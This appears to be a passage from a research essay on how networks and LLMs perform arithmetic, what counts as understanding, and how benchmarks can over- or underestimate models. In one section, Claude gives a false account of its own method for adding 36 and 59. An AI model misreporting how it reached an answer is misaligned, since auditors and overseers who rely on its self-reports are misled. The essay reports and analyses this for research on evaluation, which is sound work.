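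Other networks learn the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a 59-hour clock. Some of the networks rotate, which the paper calls the Clock method, and others use what it calls the Pizza method. A Pizza network finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle and works out which slice it falls in. On a 12-hour clock, 8 and 6 add up to 2, and their midpoint lies towards 7, on the line joining 7 and 1. The midpoint of every pair that adds up to 2 is on that line.

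The Pizza method can't distinguish between pairs of numbers that sit exactly opposite each other on the clock. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite on a 59-hour clock, but nearly opposite pairs are still difficult. A Pizza network got only 32.8% of sums right with one circle, but reached 100% by combining circles that have difficulty with different pairs. Only about a third of the one-layer networks with perfect scores arranged the numbers in circles at all, so a perfect score doesn't show which method a network uses.

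Clock and Pizza differ in their details, but McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of one strategy, collecting several partial clues and choosing the answer that fits them all. The Chinese remainder theorem is a similar principle. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

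### How Claude adds 36 and 59

LLMs can also add numbers by combining clues. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained a second network to imitate the model's workings using "features", units that tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced which features influenced which others.

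Claude added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimated the answer at about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, which give a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate can be rough, because any whole number within 4 of the right answer would lead to the same result.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer it had given in that conversation and found the same two routes as before. Whether the answer is right, whether the method is general and whether the explanation is true are therefore separate questions:

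| | Right answer | General method | True explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude adding 36 and 59 | yes | apparently, within limits | no |
| GPT-2 judging film reviews | usually | no | none given |
| The 113-hour network on new sums at epoch 9,000 | rarely | largely formed, but masked | none given |

Parts of Claude's method for addition are also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, which is evidence that the method is general. Like most people, Claude has memorised that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. The feature for this was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. It was also active when Claude predicted the year, 1995 (1959 + 36), in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the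 predicted year became 1998. These findings don't establish that the method works on much longer numbers.

Claude's explanation describes a correct way to add, but not the way it had added. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to develop its own method for doing it. The false account isn't evidence that Claude can't add, since few people could say how they know that 6 + 9 = 15. But it does mean that an evaluator can't learn a model's method by asking for it.

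Even when a model describes itself accurately, the description may not come from self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model might correctly call itself a transformer only because its developers trained it to. In addition to accuracy, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) therefore requires that changing the internal state would change the report, and that the model hasn't simply inferred its state from its earlier output. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* reports that models sometimes describe their internal states accurately, but not consistently.

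### Whether an unfamiliar method counts as understanding

Millière and Rathkopf count a system as competent if its method is general, even if humans don't use that method. By that standard, Claude is competent at addition to the extent that its two routes work on new sums.

Other accounts of understanding have stricter requirements. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) holds that understanding requires grasping why an action works, so a system that succeeds but invents the mechanism does not understand. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites Mitchell and Krakauer's view that understanding is causal knowledge about concepts, held in mental models of the world and oneself. The review notes that whether a machine understands can depend on which account is used.

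A pocket calculator meets the first standard, because it has a general method for every sum that fits its display, yet few people would say it understands addition. One answer is that a person has to decide what to type in. In the citation example, Claude had to recognise that the text called for addition and find the two numbers, one of which wasn't in the text. Lindsey and colleagues don't yet know exactly how it does this.

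The stricter standard is ambiguous. It could require knowing why a method works or knowing which method one has just used. A child may add reliably for years without being able to say why carrying works. Claude may well be able to explain that, but it was wrong about whether it had carried, so its false report bears only on the second ability. Getting correct totals requires neither. A tutor needs the first to find a pupil's mistake, and an auditor who relies on a model's account of its own decisions needs the model to have the second.

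### Criteria that look inside the model

Some philosophers have tried to define understanding by a model's internal organisation. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three levels of understanding. A model grasps a concept if one internal feature links the concept's many forms, such as pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and mentions of it in different languages. It grasps a fact if it has connected two features, such as those for Michael Jordan and basketball. It grasps a principle if it replaces memorised facts with a compact procedure, as the clock networks did.

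Their 2026 paper adds that a model must not only have a good procedure but also activate it, apply it correctly and use it to determine the output. This matters because an LLM runs many mechanisms at once, some good and some crude. Queloz and Beckmann compare the model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for their successors, but which must finally return a single verdict.

In 2024 Vafa and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict a Manhattan taxi's next turn. Nearly all its turns were legal, but some implied streets that could not exist, and it did much worse when the researchers forced detours. They concluded that it was very far from recovering the city's street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later found an accurate map inside the network and traced the model's errors to the part that tracks the taxi's position, which became unreliable on long or diverted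 trips. Vafa's team had underestimated what the model had learned about the streets, but they were right that it couldn't be trusted to navigate.

In other cases a sound mechanism is active but a worse one outweighs it. Researchers found a part of one model that correctly tracked whether a conclusion followed from its premises, but other parts tracked how plausible the statements sounded and often overrode it. Rai and colleagues studied a similar conflict in a bracket-balancing task and raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100% by strengthening the reliable mechanisms. This is strong evidence of a hidden ability if the improvement holds on problems that weren't used to choose which mechanisms to strengthen.

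Queloz and Beckmann also warn that neither an unused procedure nor a crude shortcut shows that a model lacks understanding. When a model doesn't use a known procedure, another may be doing the same job. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could perform a task, and found several sets with little overlap. A crude shortcut may be only part of a method. For example, Claude's rough estimate would be a poor way to add on its own, but together with the last digit it gives the exact answer. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) likewise allows understanding to be spread across several components.

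Because a model contains so many mechanisms, its defender could always suppose that a good one is hidden somewhere. Queloz and Beckmann limit this excuse by requiring the good mechanism to control the output. By their definition, the 113-hour network did not understand the new sums it got wrong at epoch 9,000, even though it had already learned most of the procedure. Millière and Rathkopf would say that it was already competent and that the memorised answers were interfering. Queloz and Beckmann's description is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust the network's answers, while Millière and Rathkopf's is more useful to a developer deciding whether to keep training it.

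### How researchers can misread a network

People name the features, and they may see familiar ideas in unfamiliar machinery. Lindsey and colleagues sorted features into groups by hand and acknowledge that their simplified diagrams are subjective. They can test a label by experiment. When Claude read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, features they had labelled "preeclampsia" became active, although the word wasn't in the text. Claude suggested asking about visual disturbances, a sign of that condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, it suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a different diagnosis. The features affected the answer, but this doesn't prove that the label covers everything they respond to.

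Researchers can also find information in a network that the network hardly uses. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network had three extra circles plainly visible in how it represented numbers. The network was 99.7% accurate using only its three main circles, and 16.7% accurate using only the extra ones, which were probably left over from an earlier stage of training. Similarly, an LLM may hardly use an internal signal that seems to track what a character believes, unless changing the signal also changes the LLM's answer.

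Researchers can test whether a feature inside a model affects its output by changing the feature's strength, but the change can be unnaturally large. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Anthropic forced Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, after which the model said it was the bridge. This shows that the feature can affect the output, but its ordinary effect may be much smaller.

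Results from small networks only partly carry over to LLMs. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that three mid-sized LLMs represent numbers on a helix and add with a version of the Clock method. The interpretability company Goodfire also found number circles in Llama 3.1 8B. But when asked which month comes six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts 14 to February, rather than going halfway round a 12-month circle, according to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. It appears to use the same machinery for ordinary sums and days of the week. Goodfire says its account is incomplete, partly because its experiments pushed the circles far beyond their normal range. Another team, whose work Queloz and Beckmann cite, described arithmetic in Llama 3 as a collection of shortcuts that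 each work for a limited range of numbers.

Published examples may also make models' methods look more orderly than they are. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their case studies from those. If orderly methods are easier to trace than messy ones, they will be over-represented in the cases researchers can explain. Tracing is also slow. In 2025 it took a few hours to understand how a model handled a prompt of a few dozen words, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers.

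## Evaluation designs that guard against both errors

Tracing a model's internal workings is slow, so most evaluators still have to judge models by their test results. Good test design lowers the risk of missing a model's ability or crediting it with one it doesn't have. The first step is to decide what the test measures, and many benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) are vague about this.

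### An audit of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out those that did not seem to present a suitable LLM benchmark. 29 experts checked the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each paper, they recorded how it defined the ability it tested, where the questions came from, how it scored the answers and what it concluded.

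About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 48% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. Of the papers, 53% gave evidence that their test measured what it was supposed to, 32% included a comparison with people, and only 16% used a statistical test or reported any uncertainty. On a test of 200 questions, two equally good models can easily differ by five points by chance, so many published rankings may mean little.

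The audit also found common practices that can underestimate what a model knows. Four in five benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, which can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. About one in five required answers in a structured format such as JSON, which a model can get wrong even when it knows the answer.

These percentages are approximate because one reviewer assessed most of the papers, and when a second reviewer assessed 46 of them, agreement was only moderate. The audit also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference.

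Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the ability, keep other demands out of the test, choose representative questions, explain the limits of any reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse the models' mistakes and argue for the test's validity. They illustrate the advice with GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Its makers wanted to test reasoning, but the problems also require arithmetic, so they gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would give every model this help by letting it answer with an expression such as 3 × (14 + 5), which the scoring program would work out.

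### Eight safeguards

The experiments on people and on models suggest eight safeguards, some of which overlap with those recommendations.

| Safeguard | Error it mainly guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Matched conditions | whichever one the unequal help would cause | testing people and models afresh |
| Several formats for one capacity | underestimation | writing and checking more versions |
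| New items beside familiar ones | overestimation | replacing items once they become public |
| Repeated trials | both | paying for every extra run |
| Scoring blind to source and style | both | preparing the answers for grading |
| Items by people who don't share the designers' assumptions | underestimation | finding these writers and settling disagreements |
| Criteria fixed in advance | both | less freedom to follow up surprises |
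| Outcomes checked without a judge's impression | both | building reliable checks |

Matching the conditions for people and models can reverse a result, as it did when LLMs received examples of nested sentences like those the human participants had practised on. But identical conditions can still put one side at a disadvantage. Millière and Rathkopf point out that a person solving the letter-string puzzles can look back at the shuffled alphabet while counting. The same counting is much harder for a model without tools.

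Some models are also better prepared for a test than others because their developers trained them on more material that resembles it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes giving every model practice through reinforcement learning before the test. The models' rankings on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MathQA, agreed much more closely after this practice, so unequal familiarity had probably distorted the original rankings. The drawback is that the evaluator is then testing altered models instead of the ones people use.

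Using several formats helps show whether a model failed because it lacks the ability or because of how it was tested. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows two requirements from psychology. Different tests of the same ability should give similar results, and those results should be more similar to each other than to results from tests of other abilities. This safeguard fails if all the formats share the same obstacle. An evaluator who reports only the best result may also overestimate the model. Suppose a model without the ability has a 5% chance of reaching the pass mark in any one format. If the evaluator tries eight formats and the results are independent, the chance of at least one undeserved pass is 34%.

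New items reveal dependence on familiar ones only if the two sets are about equally hard. Evaluators can estimate the difference in difficulty by giving both sets to people:

unexplained drop = (model on familiar − model on new) − (people on familiar − people on new)

If a model's score falls from 85 to 60 and people's scores fall from 80 to 70, subtracting the human drop leaves 15 of the model's 25 points to explain. This correction is imperfect, because what makes an item harder for people may not make it harder for a model. New items also have to stay out of models' training data. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some of them secret and putting a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters, in those that designers publish. Developers can use the string to remove the test from their training data, and a model that can reproduce the string has probably seen the test.

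Repeated trials separate a lucky or unlucky answer from a typical one. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) estimates a model's success rate on each item from ten attempts. If the true rate is p and the model makes N independent attempts, the variance of the estimate is

p(1 − p) / N

For an item that a model gets right half the time, the standard error of the measured success rate is about 16 percentage points after ten attempts and 5 points after a hundred. Averaging over many items makes the overall score much more precise. Repeated attempts can also reveal an ability that a model rarely shows. Bean and colleagues mention an evaluation by Phuong and colleagues in which the models could do the tasks but usually didn't, so the best results came from answers they were unlikely to give. Repetition doesn't help when the same fault in the test causes every failure.

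Blind scoring has to hide more than the author's name, because automated judges can favour text that is familiar to them, whoever wrote it. Evaluators can extract and grade only the final answer, or rewrite every answer in the same plain style. Research on first impressions of autistic speakers did something similar by using transcripts to remove voice and appearance, with mixed results. A program that rewrites an answer might also correct it, so the evaluator should compare a sample of the rewrites with the originals. If the ability being tested includes style, as in explaining a diagnosis kindly, removing the style removes part of what the test should measure.

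Test designers easily overlook demands that cause them no trouble. An autistic item writer might notice that a question about a conversation has two sensible answers, and an engineer who knows how models divide text into tokens might notice that a question about meaning also tests spelling. But these outside writers have their own assumptions, and if designers ask them to look for questions that models get wrong, the test will exaggerate how often models fail.

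Gilestro's concession test requires sceptics to fix their criteria in advance. Evaluators should also decide beforehand which results would count as success, as failure or as undecided. For example, an evaluator might credit a model with an ability if it scores at least 80% on new items in two formats, conclude that it lacks the ability if it scores below 30% in every format, and otherwise run more tests. The cut-offs are partly arbitrary, and announcing them early doesn't improve a poor test.

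The criteria must also be hard to meet by accident. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, quote the psychologist Paul Meehl's advice that good theories should be "subjected to grave danger". They apply it to studies that give an LLM a personality questionnaire and find its average scores similar to people's. A model that answers 4 to every statement, on a scale from 1 to 5, gets 4 points for "I am outgoing" and 2 for "I am quiet", where the scoring is reversed. Its average is 3, which is within the range of people's trait averages in one large sample (2.89 to 3.66). A model that ignored the questions could therefore seem to have a human personality.

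When a program can check the outcome, fluent writing earns no credit. The clearest cases are running code and checking a proof step by step. The check can still pass wrong answers or fail correct ones, as OpenAI's audits of coding tests showed. Nobody can write such a program for many social abilities, though evaluators can sometimes ask the person who made a remark whether a model interpreted it correctly.

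### Separating format from familiarity

Evaluators can combine several of these safeguards in a crossed design, which varies two features of a test independently. Suppose they have familiar and new maths problems of equal difficulty. They give half of each kind in a light format, where the model just states the answer, and the other half in a heavy format, where the model has to fill in a long form with strict rules. The scores in this example are invented percentages.

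| | Familiar, light | Familiar, heavy | New, light | New, heavy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92 | 70 | 88 | 45 | 73.75 |
| Model B | 92 | 88 | 50 | 46 | 69 |

The two models have quite different weaknesses, but their averages are fairly similar. They would also look similar on a test that used only familiar problems in the light format, where both score 92, or only new problems in the heavy format, where they score 45 and 46.

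In the light format, Model A scores only 4 points lower on new problems than on familiar ones, so it seems to have a general method. The heavy format lowers its score by 22 points on familiar problems and 43 on new ones, an average of 32.5. An evaluator who saw only its score of 45 would underestimate its mathematical ability. Model B scores 4 points lower in the heavy format, but 42 points lower on new problems in either format. An evaluator who saw only its scores of 92 and 88 on familiar problems would overestimate its ability.

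Model A's score of 88 on the new problems in the light format also rules out faulty or extremely hard problems as the explanation for Model B's low score. The problems could still require some skill that only Model B lacks, so the evaluator should look at Model B's mistakes before blaming memorisation.

The strict format lowers Model A's score by about twice as many points on new problems as on familiar ones. The model may be unable to handle a new problem and a strict format at once, or it may have seen the familiar problems with similar formats. With 100 problems in each of the four conditions, the 21-point difference between the two losses would have a standard error of about 8 points, so it would probably be real. The 4-point drop from 92 to 88 could easily be due to chance.

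An average also depends on how many items of each kind the test contains. With equal numbers, Model A leads by almost 5 points. If 80% of the problems were familiar, still split evenly between the formats, Model B would lead by 82 to 78. Real tests have this problem too. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of many subjects, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A simple average over all the questions gives law almost six times as much weight as chemistry.

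### Questions that work differently for different groups

A crossed design can reveal an unfair demand only if the evaluator thinks of varying it. Psychometricians, who study how tests measure people, can find questions that may be unfair without knowing the cause beforehand. They look for differential item functioning, which occurs when people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. For example, a maths question in complicated English may be harder for someone still learning English than for an equally good mathematician who is fluent.

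A common version uses logistic regression:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

p is the probability of a correct answer, and R is the person's score on the rest of the test, which stands in for ability. G is 0 for the comparison group and 1 for the group that may be at a disadvantage. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, only ability matters. A negative β₂ means the question is harder for the second group, and β₃ allows the gap to change with ability.

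Suppose, with invented values, that β₀ = −4, β₁ = 0.4, β₂ = −1 and β₃ = 0. For people who got 10 of the other questions right, the right-hand side is 0 in the comparison group and −1 in the other group. Their chances of answering correctly are 50% and 27% respectively, even though they scored the same on the rest of the test.

A gap like this doesn't prove the question is unfair. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) recommends checking whether the extra skill that causes the gap is part of what the test is meant to measure. If it is, keeping the question may be reasonable. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, used language models to search 42,180 questions from US school tests of English and maths for words linked to such gaps. Many of the words came from minor topics that the test designers had deliberately included.

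Applying the method to people and LLMs is harder, because it assumes that both groups have the same underlying trait. Sühr and colleagues compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would think the robot was dead if the number was zero. The formal requirement is measurement invariance:

P(answers | trait, group) = P(answers | trait)

Two test-takers with the same amount of the trait being measured should be equally likely to get any given question right, whatever group they belong to. In an invented test with ten recall questions and ten diagram questions, a student gets five of each kind right, while a chatbot gets all the recall questions right and all the diagram questions wrong. Both score 10, so a method that matches test-takers by total score treats them as about equally able. It will then tend to flag the recall questions as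 too easy for chatbots and the diagram questions as too hard for them. But the student and the chatbot have different combinations of abilities, and the method can't identify which questions are unfair.

Personality tests provide evidence that a test designed for people may not measure the same thing in an AI system. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a study in which three LLMs tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites. Their answers didn't group into the five traits that people's answers do, even when they scored well on a standard measure of consistency. A mathematics test may transfer better than a personality test, but researchers have to check whether it does.

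LLMs' answers also vary less than people's, which makes it harder to estimate how difficult each question is. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), ten LLMs systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a Brazilian national exam.

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) compares students with six chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on two tests. One was a 22-question chemistry test taken by 931 students, and the other was a 40-question university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. Each chatbot took each test 20 times. Logistic regression flagged ten questions on each test as ones on which humans and chatbots diverged.

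Chemistry experts then examined the flagged chemistry questions. The chatbots did relatively well when the wrong options were based on common misconceptions, such as the idea that table salt consists of atoms instead of ions. They did relatively badly on questions whose diagrams left out the water molecules. On one of these, 92% of students answered correctly, but only 48% of the chatbots' answers were right. Some of the other questions that favoured students depended on a subtle phrase or required a long calculation.

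The researchers also used an older method, Mantel–Haenszel, which divides test-takers into bands by ability and compares the groups within each band. It flagged the same 20 questions, but the published tables give the opposite direction for all of them. The paper treats this as disagreement between the methods. A reversed label seems more likely, because the Mantel–Haenszel results as published give chatbots the advantage on the diagram question where they scored 48%.

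To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random groups of students 50 times. Logistic regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, most false alarms came from three questions that had little relation to the rest of the test, so the researchers recommend leaving such questions out. But this check probably makes the method look too reliable. Each random group was made up of different students, while the chatbots' 120 answer sheets came from only six models, so one model's quirk could appear on 20 of them.

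The chatbots and students also worked under different conditions. Each chatbot received the whole test as a PDF and had to return a list of final answers, which may have left it less room for working than the students had. Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a common ability and that newer models may have seen the questions in training. The study is useful for finding questions that deserve a closer look, but it can't show that a question measures the same ability in students and chatbots.

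Comparing LLMs' results in different languages avoids some of these difficulties, because the test-takers are all models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that, on average across ten languages, 48.3% of the questions in MGSM, a multilingual set of school maths problems, worked differently than in English. For MMLU, the average was 31.8% across six languages, with Swahili the highest at 69%. A bad translation or a model's uneven knowledge of the language could cause such a difference, and each calls for a different remedy.

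### Ability profiles

Another approach is to describe what each question demands and then work out which demands a model can meet. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues defined 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other minds, each running from 0 to 5 or above. They suggest that the marble question might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities.

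GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on each of the 18 scales. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with those agreed by five people. The researchers tested 15 LLMs and defined a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, using only questions that are no more demanding on any other scale. A model's 18 results form its ability profile.

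The ability profile depends much less on which questions a test includes than average accuracy does. Llama 3.1 405B correctly answered 62% of the questions that mainly required knowledge of natural science, which corresponded to an ability of 4.3. If a test repeated the hardest of those questions 500 times, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its estimated ability would still be 4.3.

Two of the 18 scales correspond to the two errors of evaluation. One rates how unusual a question is, because a model may have memorised common questions and seem more able than it is. The other rates how much work a question involves, because occasional slips on a long task can make a model seem less able than it is. An extra measure records how easy an answer is to guess.

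Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to predict whether each model would answer a question correctly. They scored the predictions as Steyvers and colleagues had scored people's confidence, by how often right answers ranked above wrong ones (guessing would score 0.5). The average was 0.84 for new questions from tasks the predictor had been trained on, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict from the question text did equally well on the known tasks but slightly worse on new ones (0.79), and its results fell much further on new benchmarks.

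Microsoft's announcement of the research, titled *ADeLe* after the set of rated questions, reports an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This may be a misreading of the 2025 paper, in which GPT-4o's result is 0.88 for known tasks and 0.85 for new ones. Those results are on a ranking measure, which is different from the percentage of correct predictions.

Most of the scales come from research on human and animal abilities, so they could miss something that is hard only for models. Predicting results on new tasks helps check for this, because a missing demand would make the predictions worse. Predictive performance fell to 0.75 on new benchmarks, most steeply for the reasoning models, so such gaps may exist. Only about 300 questions cover understanding other minds. GPT-4o judged how unusual each question was without looking at any model's training data, so a low rating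 can't prove contamination.

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop using human tests on AI and develop tests specifically for it. Ability profiles partly meet this demand. They borrow names such as "reasoning" from psychology, but they don't compare a model's score with a human average, and researchers can correct a scale that fails to predict what models do. A high score for "understanding other minds" means that a model can answer demanding questions of that kind, whether or not it does so as a person would.

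### What a benchmark score can support

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, warns in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) that test scores can mislead us, especially when we compare people with machines. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He thinks they have serious faults that researchers can fix, and he studies why they have driven progress anyway.

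Benchmarks can be good at ranking models even when the scores mean little. An article from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, with the same title as the book, describes a test of this. Researchers built ImageNot, a messy collection of pictures meant to differ from ImageNet as much as possible except in size. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures, by contrast, often differ even between similar collections.

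Every design in that experiment learned from the same pictures, but LLM developers choose their own training data. This may explain why LLM rankings can differ between maths tests until every model has had practice. In the crossed example, Model B beats Model A on familiar problems in the heavy format, and Model A wins easily on new problems in the light format. Even a reliable ranking wouldn't show whether the best model understands the subject, because a weak model can rank first if the others are weaker.

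*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that each kind of claim based on a score needs its own assumptions. Showing that engineers have improved an image classifier is different from showing that a weather model is good enough to guide policy. With LLMs, people often mistake evidence that a model can do something for evidence that a product will do it. Evaluators who simplify the format, allow extra time and count the best of several attempts may learn what a model is capable of, but its users rarely get those conditions, so critics can reasonably object that such testing inflates claims about deployed systems.

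Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that a benchmark can guide research without certifying that a system is ready for a particular job. An evaluator can meet the objection by reporting both kinds of result. If a company's product has to solve new problems and fill in strict forms, Model A's relevant score is 45, however good its mathematics is. From its 88 in the light format, the developers can infer that a simpler form, or separate software to fill in the form, might fix much of the problem. They shouldn't advertise the 88 until they have made that change and tested the complete product.

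Which error is more serious depends on the decision. When a hospital is choosing software to calculate drug doses, overestimating the software is more dangerous, so the hospital should test the exact product under ordinary working conditions. Underestimation is more dangerous when a developer is checking whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, so the developer should give the model tools, time and many attempts, because an attacker would do the same.
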